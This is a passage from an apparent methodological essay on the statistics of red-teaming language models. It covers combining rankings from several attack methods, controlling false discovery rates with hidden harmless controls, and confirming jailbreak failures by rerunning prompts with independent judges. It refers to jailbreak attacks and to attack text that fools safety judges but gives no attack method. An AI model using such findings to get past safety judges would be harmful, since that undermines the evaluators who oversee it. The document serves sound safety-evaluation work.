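If the team keeps only one list from the family, it should choose that list before seeing the results, or at random. A better option is to multiply each prompt's ranks within the family and then rank the prompts again from 1 to 500. If the two lists are copies, a prompt in 24th place stays there. If they are independent, a prompt that ranks 24th in both would come about 8th in the family's list, because only about seven harmless prompts would do better by chance. Ranking again therefore keeps most of the information in the second list when there is any. Taking each prompt's better rank without ranking again would nearly double a harmless prompt's chance of a place near the top.

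Deciding what counts as a family is harder. In the models Kohli tested, errors were almost as correlated across model families as within them. If red-teaming judges are similar, grouping them by developer would achieve little. If a correlation of 0.2 remained between the three families' lists, the stated p-value for a prompt ranked 7th in each would still be about five times too small, according to a gamma approximation.

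Families can also merge. If methods A and B share a judge, and B and C share a helper model, all three belong in one family. If merging leaves only one family, a prompt's p-value is its rank divided by N, and its pfp is 1 at every position.

### Shuffling some things together

A team can also keep all six lists and shuffle the three families separately, moving each prompt's two ranks within a family together. This preserves any dependence between the two lists in a family, so the team doesn't have to measure it. When the lists in each family are identical, this gives the same 0.0037 as merging them. RankProd no longer shuffles anything, so the team would have to write its own script.

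Shuffling a family together also preserves its agreement about real failures, which makes the estimate too cautious. Suppose all six methods put the same 50 risky prompts in their top 50, in independent random orders. If the team shuffles every list separately, a given prompt has a one in a million chance of reaching all six top 50s. If it shuffles by family, the chance is one in a thousand, because each family's two top 50s contain the same prompts. The team would still expect only 0.5 prompts to reach all six by chance, compared with the 50 it observed, so the extra caution makes little difference in this case.

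Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010), in *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, show how much the choice of shuffle can matter. They studied tests of whether a set of related genes contains unusually many active ones. They randomly reassigned the sample labels in 202 real datasets, so that every finding was false. A common test that treats genes as independent should have produced a false finding in at most 5% of the relabelled datasets, but the rate was often above 50% and sometimes above 80%. Resampling whole samples, which kept each sample's gene readings together, controlled this false-positive rate.

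Gatti and colleagues could shuffle the sample labels without disturbing the correlations between genes, because the labels were separate from the gene readings. A red team that has only ranks can't do this, so it has to decide for itself which correlations are noise.

Shuffling only within harm categories, such as fraud or weapons, addresses a different problem, which is that methods can share a bias toward a whole category. It assumes that harmless prompts are interchangeable within a category but not across the whole pool. Suppose three methods overrate the same 50 harmless weapons prompts in a pool of 500. An ordinary shuffle gives a pfp of about 0.01 at the top of the merged list. A shuffle within categories compares the weapons prompts only with each other, so their shared advantage disappears.

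But the restricted shuffle also hides real risk that a whole category shares. If the target failed on all 50 weapons prompts, the test would usually detect none of them. Small categories are also a problem because a prompt that ranks first among n prompts in three lists can't have a p-value below 1/n³. If only one prompt in a pool of 500 stands out, it needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, so its category must contain at least 22 prompts. The team also has to fix the categories before seeing the rankings, and the categories will only help if they match whatever causes the false agreement.

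The team could move all the rewordings of one request together as a block. If the blocks are equal in size, this barely changes the expected number of chance entries, as with the families of ten described earlier, so it barely changes the pfp. It does make a long list less surprising. In Natarajan and colleagues' prostate cancer example, four genes reached the top 25 in at least two of four studies. The chance of finding that many is 0.0006 if the genes are independent and 0.015 if they come in pairs that always rank together.

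The team should therefore also report how often the shuffled lists produce as many entries as the real ones. However, blocks of different sizes are hard to swap, and it is usually simpler to keep only one wording of each request before ranking.

### Brown's correction

Brown's method widens the null distribution instead of reshuffling the lists. It starts from Fisher's statistic, X², which is twice the t used earlier, so its mean is 2K and its variance is four times that of t. Cinar and Viechtbauer explain the remaining steps. Brown's method divides X² by c and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with f degrees of freedom, where

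c = variance / (2 × mean)

f = 2 × mean² / variance

For six lists in three identical pairs, the mean is 12 and the variance is 48, so c is 2 and f is 6. The method halves the statistic and compares it with the chi-squared distribution for three lists, which is exactly right for a large pool. A prompt that ranks 24th in all six lists gets a p-value of 0.0057. This is higher than the true value of 0.0037 because the chi-squared distribution is continuous, whereas ranks are whole numbers.

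The correction is less accurate when some lists count more than others. In the earlier example of four lists, one of which was a copy, the true chance at t = 20 was 0.00018, and the uncorrected formula gave 0.0000032. Brown's method gives 0.00009, so it removes most of the error but still understates the chance by half. It does worse in the earlier case where two methods agree on only a few unusual prompts.

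In simulations based on real genetic data for 30,910 genes, Cinar and Viechtbauer found that Brown's method kept the average false positive rate at the intended 5%. Adjusting Fisher's method by the effective number of tests did not bring the rate close enough to 5%. But they tested each gene only at the 5% level, so their results give little evidence about p-values near 0.0001. They could also calculate the correlations from the genetic variants, without using the outcome they were testing.

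Red-team rankings provide no such separate source, and estimating the correlation from the complete lists can leave the team with no discoveries. Suppose four methods place the same 50 risky prompts in their top 50, in independent random orders, and rank 450 harmless ones at random. The correlation between the logarithms of their ranks is about 0.59, entirely because of the risky prompts. The correction should use the correlation among harmless prompts, which is zero. Without a correction for correlation, Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 would flag most of the 50. If the team used 0.59 in Brown's method, even a prompt ranked first by all four methods would get a p-value of about 0.0004, too high to pass Benjamini–Hochberg on its own, and the final list would almost always be empty.

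The version in *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* estimates the covariances from the data being analysed, so a red team that copied it would risk this mistake. *Directional integration and pathway enrichment analysis for multi-omics data* recommends corrections like Brown's for most combinations of biological datasets, but adds that they require well-calibrated p-values from each dataset. Brown's method therefore can't help if some harmless prompts are more likely than others to rank near the top of a single list.

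### Rules that assume nothing about dependence

Some rules for combining p-values are valid however the p-values depend on each other. The best known is Bonferroni's, which multiplies the smallest of K p-values by K. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, discuss several others, including twice the average and e (about 2.72) times the geometric mean. The geometric mean rule applies directly to rank products, since the geometric mean of the values r/N is the rank product divided by N. For small K, the exact multiplier is slightly lower than e, about 2.52 for three lists and 2.71 for six.

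The plain average of several p-values isn't always a valid p-value, because dependence between them can make low averages too common. For example, two p-values can be related so that whenever one is below 0.1, the two add up to exactly 0.1. Their average is then 0.05 in 10% of cases, twice the 5% limit for a valid p-value.

These rules are useful when each method can produce a very small p-value. For example, the rule that takes twice the average combines six p-values of 0.00001 into 0.00002. But a p-value based on a single rank can't be smaller than 1/N, and on rank data none of these rules can produce a discovery with Benjamini–Hochberg.

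This is because a prompt picked at random from the 500 is equally likely to hold any rank in each list, however the lists are related. A rule that is valid under every dependence must therefore give it a combined p-value of α or less with probability at most α, so at most a share α of the 500 prompts can have combined p-values that low. To list k prompts at a tolerated false discovery rate q, Benjamini–Hochberg needs k combined p-values of at most kq/500. At most kq prompts can have combined p-values that low, which is fewer than k for any q below 1.

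*Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) describes stronger rules for combining p-values that are exchangeable, which here means that the order of the methods doesn't matter. Four copies of one list are exchangeable, so using these rules still doesn't distinguish copies from real agreement.

The harmonic mean and the Cauchy combination, which averages transformed p-values, are less strict. According to *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025), they are not penalized for the number of p-values when all of them are identical, but would need substantial and often very conservative corrections to be valid under every form of dependence. Even without those corrections, the harmonic mean can't select any prompts from a pool of 500 at a tolerated false discovery rate below about 15%. This is because the reciprocals of any k prompts' ranks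 in one list add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which limits how many prompts can have a low harmonic mean.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli factor, 6.79 for 500 prompts, still allows discoveries but doesn't correct for dependence between methods. In the example with three pairs of copied lists, it would move the cut-off for a prompt that stands out alone from 24th place in every list to 17th. A harmless prompt's true chance of doing that well is about 0.0013, so at least one would pass in nearly half of all pools of 500 harmless prompts, despite the nominal 5% guarantee.

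### Robust rank aggregation

Robust rank aggregation is a popular alternative to the rank product. *MetaOmixTools* (2026), a web tool for biologists, uses the rank product for lists with measurements and robust rank aggregation for lists that give only an order.

The method divides a prompt's ranks by N and sorts them from best to worst. For each position j, it calculates the probability that at least j of K random ranks would match or beat the j-th one. It then multiplies the smallest of these probabilities by K to correct for choosing the smallest of K.

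This makes the method robust to a few poor lists, but it doesn't measure agreement among them. In the earlier example, prompt A has ranks of 1, 1, 480 and 490 out of 500, and prompt B has ranks of 20, 25, 30 and 35. Robust rank aggregation gives both a p-value of about 0.000096, so either could pass at 0.05 even if no other prompt did. A's evidence comes entirely from its two first places.

It also assumes that a harmless prompt's ranks are independent across lists, and copied lists can distort its p-values more than the rank product's. If six methods all rank a prompt 24th, the smallest chance is (24/500)⁶, which gives a p-value of about 0.00000007 after multiplying by six. If the lists come in three identical pairs, a harmless prompt reaches the top 24 in all of them with probability (24/500)³, or 0.00011, about 1,500 times that p-value.

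The table compares the p-values for this prompt under each rule.

| Rule | Stated p-value | Assumption about the six lists |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rank aggregation | 0.00000007 | All six are independent |
| Rank product, six lists | 0.000095 | All six are independent |
| Rank product, one list per family | 0.0037 | The three families are independent |
| Brown's method | 0.0057 | The correlations among harmless prompts are known |
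| Twice the average | 0.096 | None |
| e times the geometric mean | 0.13 | None |
| Bonferroni | 0.29 | None |

### The irreproducible discovery rate

Another approach is to estimate from the lists themselves how far down they agree. *Measuring reproducibility of high-throughput experiments* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2011) developed the irreproducible discovery rate (IDR) for this purpose, mainly for comparing two lists. The method starts by plotting the share of items that appear in the top fraction t of both lists. This share is t if the lists agree perfectly and t² if they are independent. If the curve follows t at first and then bends towards t², the bend suggests where real signals give way to noise.

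A statistical model then divides the items into two groups. Items in the reproducible group tend to score higher, and their scores in the two lists are usually positively correlated. Items in the irreproducible group score lower, and their scores in the two lists are independent. The model uses the ranks to estimate the size of the reproducible group and how strongly its scores are correlated, then gives each item a probability of belonging to the irreproducible group. The IDR of a selection is the average of these probabilities over the selected items.

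Unlike the rank product, the IDR doesn't take its null distribution from a fixed formula. It can also work on a pool in which most items are real, and Li and colleagues tested it successfully on simulated data with 65% real signals. But it still assumes that noise is independent between lists. If one list were a copy of the other, there would be no independent noise, so the model would have no basis for classifying any item as irreproducible.

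The original method also leaves out items that appear in only one list. When Li and colleagues compared nine programs for finding where proteins bind to DNA, 23% to 78% of the reported sites had a match in the repeat experiment and entered the analysis. Wei and Ji (2013), in *A Survival Copula Mixture Model for Comparing Two Genomic Rank Lists*, warn that two lists with little overlap can therefore look highly reproducible if they agree on the few items they share. Two red-teamers that report only their successes could look reproducible for the same reason.

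Li and colleagues also tested what happens when some of the noise is reproducible. In 100 simulated datasets of 10,000 items each, 65% of the items were real signals, 28% were independent noise, and 7% were noise with a correlation of 0.64 between the two lists. The model estimated the share of real signals at 66.9%, which is slightly too high, and its IDR was lower than the actual share of false items among those selected.

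This was a fairly mild test, because the reproducible noise had the same average score as the rest of the noise. Harmless prompts that several red-teamers overrate would get scores that are high as well as similar across those red-teamers. The model would probably put these prompts in the reproducible group. That would be correct, since another red-teamer with the same fault would also rank them highly, but they would still be false discoveries.

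## What can labelled controls and fresh runs of the prompts add?

Labelled controls and fresh runs provide evidence from outside the rankings. Controls are prompts that the team already knows are harmless. The team hides them in the pool to see how high harmless prompts rank when several methods make the same mistakes. In fresh runs, the team tests the listed prompts by sending each one to the target again and counting the failures.

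### Hiding harmless prompts in the pool

The team mixes m controls with the N candidates and has every method rank them all together, with the labels hidden. Each candidate then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of controls with an equal or smaller rank product) / (m + 1)

With 999 controls, a candidate that three controls match or beat has a p-value of 4/1,000, or 0.004.

Because the controls go through the same methods as the candidates, the null distribution includes the methods' shared errors. If a shared judge overrates prompts with alarming words, it also overrates the controls that contain such words, and a harmless candidate is ranked against those controls. Even if four methods produce identical lists, a harmless candidate exchangeable with the m controls is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places among them. With m = 999, it ranks above all the controls with probability 1/1,000,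 which is its p-value.

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use it to find outliers, such as fraudulent payments, by comparing each new item with a reference set of normal ones. The p-values aren't independent, because they all depend on the same reference set. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is of a positive kind under which Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate (FDR).

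Their proof assumes a scoring rule built from separate examples, but a prompt's rank depends on everything else in the pool. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) lets the score depend on the whole pool, provided that swapping the labels of controls and candidates would leave every score unchanged. A rank product, a rank sum and a single method's ranking all meet this condition. If the team chooses among them in advance, the choice affects how many risky prompts it finds but not whether the p-values are valid.

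Marandon and colleagues also give a shortcut. If a cut-off admits L candidates and c controls, the estimated share of false discoveries among the L candidates is

[N / (m + 1)] × (1 + c) / L

Benjamini–Hochberg lists the candidates down to the last cut-off at which this estimate is at most q. The estimate is the pfp with controls in place of shuffles. With 500 candidates and 999 controls, a cut-off that admits 24 candidates and one control gives an estimate of 0.5 × 2/24, or 4.2%.

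Controls also solve the problem of a pool with too many risky prompts. In the expert-made pool described earlier, 385 of 500 jailbreaks were universal. If the methods ranked all 385 ahead of 999 controls, the estimated false discovery rate would be 0.13%, and the team could list all 385.

### How many controls does a team need?

No p-value can be smaller than 1/(m + 1), so a small control set can support a long list of candidates but not a short one. The table shows the limits for 500 candidates with q at 0.05.

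| Controls | Smallest p-value | Fewest candidates that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, turn this into a rule of thumb. If k risky prompts are detectable, the team needs about N/(qk) controls to find nearly as many as it would if it knew the null distribution exactly. With 500 candidates and q = 0.05, the team needs about 10,000 controls if only one risky prompt is detectable, but about 40 if half the pool is detectably risky.

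Some fields can produce controls with almost no extra work. Mary and Roquain describe a search for faint galaxies, which appear as bright spots in noisy images. The astronomers reversed the signs of the dark spots to learn how bright a spot of pure noise can get, which gave them about 3.3 million controls for a similar number of tests. Red-teaming has no equivalent of these dark spots, because a prompt that the target firmly refuses doesn't show how often judges raise false alarms.

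The guarantee is also an average over possible control sets, and a team has only one. If the 999 controls are an independent random sample, a harmless candidate beats them all with probability 0.001 on average. But in about 5% of such samples, the controls rank so low that this probability is above 0.003. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that is valid for a chosen share of control sets, such as 95%, but yields fewer discoveries. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share of false discoveries that hold at all cut-offs at once, so a team could choose the length of its list after seeing the results.

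Bates and colleagues warn against combining all these p-values by Fisher's method, which a team might do to test whether the pool contains any risky prompts. With three times as many candidates as controls, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time, because an unlucky control set lowers many p-values at once.

### Which harmless prompts are suitable?

The controls work only if they are exchangeable with the harmless candidates. Ordinary benign prompts are unsuitable because, like the cooking questions in the padded pool, they would rank below the harmless candidates. The team would then list most of those harmless candidates while reporting a very low error rate.

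Prompts that failed once but not on retest are closer controls, since they have whatever makes a prompt look like a failure. They may even be too hard for candidates to outrank. If the methods rank by the original scores, each of these controls starts with a recorded failure that most harmless candidates lack, so the candidates' p-values will tend to be too large. This reduces the number of discoveries without adding false ones.

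The candidate pool is a better source of controls. Before ranking, the team draws a random sample from it, labels every sampled prompt carefully, and keeps the harmless ones as controls. The random draw then ensures exchangeability unless the labelling breaks it, which can happen in two ways.

Controls can mislead if the team verifies them with the same judge that the methods use. Suppose that 20 of 200 harmless requests reliably trigger false alarms from that judge. The team will reject those 20 as controls and keep the other 180. Any of the 20 that remain among the candidates will then outrank every control. The team therefore needs people, or a judge that makes different mistakes, to label the controls.

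The check for harmless controls can also be too strict. With a threshold of 10%, a team might insist on 95% confidence that each control is harmless, which takes 29 runs without a failure. A prompt that fails 0.1% of the time passes this check 97% of the time, but one that fails 8% of the time passes only 9% of the time. Both are below the threshold and therefore harmless by definition. The controls will nevertheless include few prompts with failure rates near 8%, which are the harmless candidates most likely to rank high. Accepting any prompt whose measured rate is at or below 10% would keep more of them.

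A lenient rule lets some risky prompts into the control set, but this is usually the safer mistake. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that such contamination often makes the p-values too large, because real outliers in the reference set tend to have high scores. If five of the 999 controls were risky prompts that outranked every candidate, the smallest p-value would rise from 0.001 to 0.006, and at least 60 of the 500 candidates would have to reach that value, instead of ten.

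Any filtering has to treat controls and candidates alike. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, describe how filtering can fail to do this in protein research, where programs compare real sequences with decoys, which are sequences known to be false. If an early filter discards more decoys than wrongly identified real sequences, the surviving decoys no longer represent the errors. A red-teamer that drops off-topic prompts before scoring could likewise discard too many controls. Methods that learn as they go should also receive the controls mixed randomly among the candidates.

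### Decoys and hidden checks

Decoys can replace p-values. In *Null-free False Discovery Rate Control Using Decoy Permutations for Multiple Testing*, He, Li and colleagues (2018) apply the idea to genes measured in two groups of samples. For each gene, they shuffle the group labels several times and recalculate the difference between the groups. In the simplest version, a gene counts as a target if its observed difference is larger than at least half of the shuffled ones, and otherwise as a decoy. A gene with no real effect is equally likely to be either, so the number of decoys near the top of the ranking estimates the number of false targets there. The method lists the targets down to the last point where (decoys + 1)/targets is at most q.

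Because of the added 1, a list at q = 0.05 must contain at least 20 targets. The proof covers independent tests, but the procedure also controlled the FDR in simulations of correlated tests.

He and colleagues shuffle the original samples, but a red team with only rank lists has no equivalent data to shuffle. It would instead have to write a harmless twin for each candidate, with the same topic, length and alarming words, and make sure a harmless candidate and its twin are equally likely to win. Doing that for 500 candidates seems harder than collecting controls, and twins that were slightly too bland would bias the result.

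The team can still use a modest number of controls to check an error rate it calculated another way. Protein researchers call this entrapment. They add sequences that can't be in the sample, hide the labels from the software and count how many of these sequences it reports. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs for one type of protein data this way, and none consistently kept the FDR within its stated level.

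Suppose a red team mixes 250 controls with 500 candidates and runs the ordinary rank product with Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05. The resulting list has 40 entries, four of which are controls. There are twice as many candidates as controls, so if nearly all the candidates are harmless, about eight of the other entries are also false. In total, about 12 of the 40 entries, or 30%, are false. Wen and colleagues prove that this calculation overestimates the false share on average, if harmless candidates and controls are equally likely to be listed.

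Counting only the four controls gives 10%, which is a lower bound. A low value therefore can't show that the error rate is under control, though several published studies have used it that way. Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier entrapment analyses and found only three valid as evidence of FDR control.

Medical researchers use known negatives for the same purpose. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* ran its analysis on 38 treatments with no causal link to the condition, including vitamin C. The spread of the results showed how far chance and bias together could move an estimate, and the researchers used it to adjust their p-values. *Objective study validity diagnostics* recommends using such results both to adjust a study's p-values and to judge whether the study is sound. A red team could use its controls in the same way. If many of them reach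 the top of the merged list, the methods evidently share errors, and the ordinary pfp isn't credible.

### Running the listed prompts again

The team sends each listed prompt to the target a fixed number of times, has people or an independent judge label the responses, and tests whether the failure rate exceeds the threshold. This measures the failure rate directly, whereas the ranks give only indirect evidence of it.

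The team can't reuse the runs that produced the ranks, because luck in those runs helped put prompts on the list. It shouldn't reuse the judge either, because if the search has already found text that fools that judge, using it again will repeat the error. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the final judge separate from the one that guides the attack, and checking it against independent labels across different attacks, languages and styles of response. They also suggest sending the unmodified request to the target the same number of times, to show how much the attack's wording adds. In Larsen's experiment, two judges with the same instructions agreed on 89.1% of labels, so people may have to settle the rest.

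With a failure-rate threshold of 10% and 20 fresh runs, a harmless prompt has at most a 4.3% chance of failing five or more times and at most a 1.1% chance of failing six or more. If the team tests 40 listed prompts and applies Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05, every prompt with at least six failures counts as a discovery if there are at least ten such prompts. The stated FDR is valid however the team chose the 40, because the fresh runs had no part in the choice. This depends on accurate labels, since a judge that wrongly flags 15% of responses would put even a perfectly safe prompt's measured failure rate above the threshold.

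Twenty runs are enough to detect prompts that fail often, but not to reliably detect those that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails half the time will almost certainly reach the cut-off of five failures in 20 runs, but one that fails 20% of the time has only a 37% chance of doing so. With 100 runs, the equivalent cut-off is 16 failures, and the second prompt's chance of reaching it rises to 87%.

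Published advice on repeated sampling often suggests far fewer runs, usually because it has a different goal. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, sampled up to five responses per prompt from small models and found that about three revealed most of the failures they could observe. If a prompt fails in 10% of runs, three runs would miss the failure 73% of the time, and a sample of five can't show what 25 would have found. They also used simple rule-based judges and counted a prompt as unsafe if any response was flagged, so some of the increase in failures found with more samples could be accumulated false alarms.

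Larsen found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response gave the same verdict as the full set of samples 92.5% of the time. Reaching 97% agreement took one response at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and ten when the samples came from a mixture of temperatures. But a verdict is easier to get right than a failure rate, because a prompt on which the model fails in one run out of ten would normally still count as a refusal.

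### From single prompts to the whole list

Fresh runs also provide an estimate of the list's error rate. If 6 of 40 listed prompts don't reproduce, the estimate is 15%. The 95% interval is about 7% to 29% by the Wilson method, which Larsen uses for similar proportions, and about 6% to 30% by the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method.

The interval's meaning depends on where the 40 prompts came from. If they are a random sample from a longer list, it estimates the share of false entries in that list. If they are the whole list, the team already knows that share, apart from testing errors, and the interval describes what the same procedure might produce on similar pools. Either way, 15% is hard to reconcile with a stated FDR of 5%. If each entry independently had a 5% chance of being false, six or more false entries out of 40 would occur about 1.4% of the time. Near-duplicates weaken this argument,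 since six rewordings of one harmless request amount to a single mistake.

"Reproduce" also needs a definition. If one failure in ten runs is enough, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of responses will confirm nearly 10% of safe prompts as failures, while a prompt that really fails 20% of the time will produce no failures in ten runs 11% of the time.

Red-teaming studies have begun to check reproducibility, but not always for individual prompts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) automatically rebuilt 30 attacks from their papers. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, and by between −16 and +20 points for individual attacks. Success rates average over requests, so this comparison doesn't establish that particular prompts reproduce.

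*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* does examine individual findings. Its framework found 47 expert-validated vulnerabilities in the model GPT-OSS-20B, and the researchers checked whether repeated trials triggered them again. They also had experts audit a sample of findings to estimate the false positive rate. However, reproducibility makes up only a fifth of each finding's score. A finding with 10 out of 10 for severity, breadth and novelty but 1 for reproducibility would score 8.2, above the study's high-severity threshold of 7. A list with a stated FDR should include only findings that reproduce.

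### How much does a reproduced failure prove?

According to Kaur, if a procedure confirms a false finding with a known probability ε and always confirms a real one, a confirmation multiplies the odds that the finding is real by 1/ε. If 10% of the tested prompts are risky, the odds for each are 1 to 9. A confirmation then raises the probability that a prompt is risky from 10% to 69% if ε is 5%, or to 92% if ε is 1%.

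Kaur asks whether a model can produce a harmful output at all, and failing to reproduce one is very weak evidence that it can't. Negative results are more useful when the question is whether the harmful output occurs more often than some threshold. If a prompt elicited harmful output half the time, a set of 20 runs would all be refusals only about once in a million sets, so 20 refusals in a row nearly rule out a rate that high.

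The team can estimate ε by running its verification procedure on controls that people have labelled. If none of 100 controls passes, ε is probably below 3%, and a confirmation multiplies the odds by at least 33. The procedure also has to catch real failures, which the team can check with prompts known to be risky. One of Kaur's hypothetical procedures reports harm for 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, so a positive result would multiply the odds that a model is unsafe by only 1.06.

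Repeating the verification multiplies the odds by 1/ε each time only if the errors are independent. If a judge mistakes a particular kind of response for a failure, it will probably do so on every run. Kaur similarly says that in adaptive attacks, a hundred probes that each build on the last are one trial, and that an independent trial has to start from scratch.

Teams should also report exactly what they counted. Kaur describes a safety disclosure for Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, but the disclosure doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response.

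### When ranking only decides what to test first

Fresh runs usually take less time than labelled controls. The framework that found the 47 vulnerabilities could process about 120 prompts and responses a minute. At that speed, running 40 listed prompts 20 times each takes about seven minutes, and running all 500 candidates 20 times each takes under an hour and a half. Verifying 999 controls with 30 runs each takes about four hours, and each method must then rank them. For a pool of this size, a team with enough time to verify the controls it needs to calibrate its p-values also has enough time to test every candidate directly.

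Reading the responses takes more work than generating them. A person spending a minute on each would need about 13 hours to read the 800 responses from 40 prompts, though an independent judge could filter out the obvious refusals first. The same framework cost about $12.50 per vulnerability and saved an estimated 3.9 hours of expert work on each, so careful verification would use up only part of the time saved.

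Controls make more sense when the team already has them, for example from prompts that failed to reproduce in earlier rounds. The team would still have to recheck them whenever the target changes. Controls are also useful when the list is too long to verify in full, or when each run takes a long time, as with an agent that works for hours. Some conversational attacks can't be rerun as fixed prompts because each message depends on the target's last reply, so the team would have to repeat the whole attack.

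In most other cases, rank aggregation becomes a way to choose which prompts to test first. The stated FDR comes from the fresh runs, so it no longer depends on the methods being independent or the prompts being interchangeable. A poor ranking wastes runs and misses risky prompts, but it doesn't make the stated FDR wrong. The team can choose between the rank product, the rank sum and a single method's list by comparing how many reproducible failures each puts in its first 40 places.

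Testing only the top of the list can't show how many risky prompts the ranking missed, so the team could also test a random 40 of the other 460. If two of those were risky, the best estimate would be 23 missed prompts, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 76.
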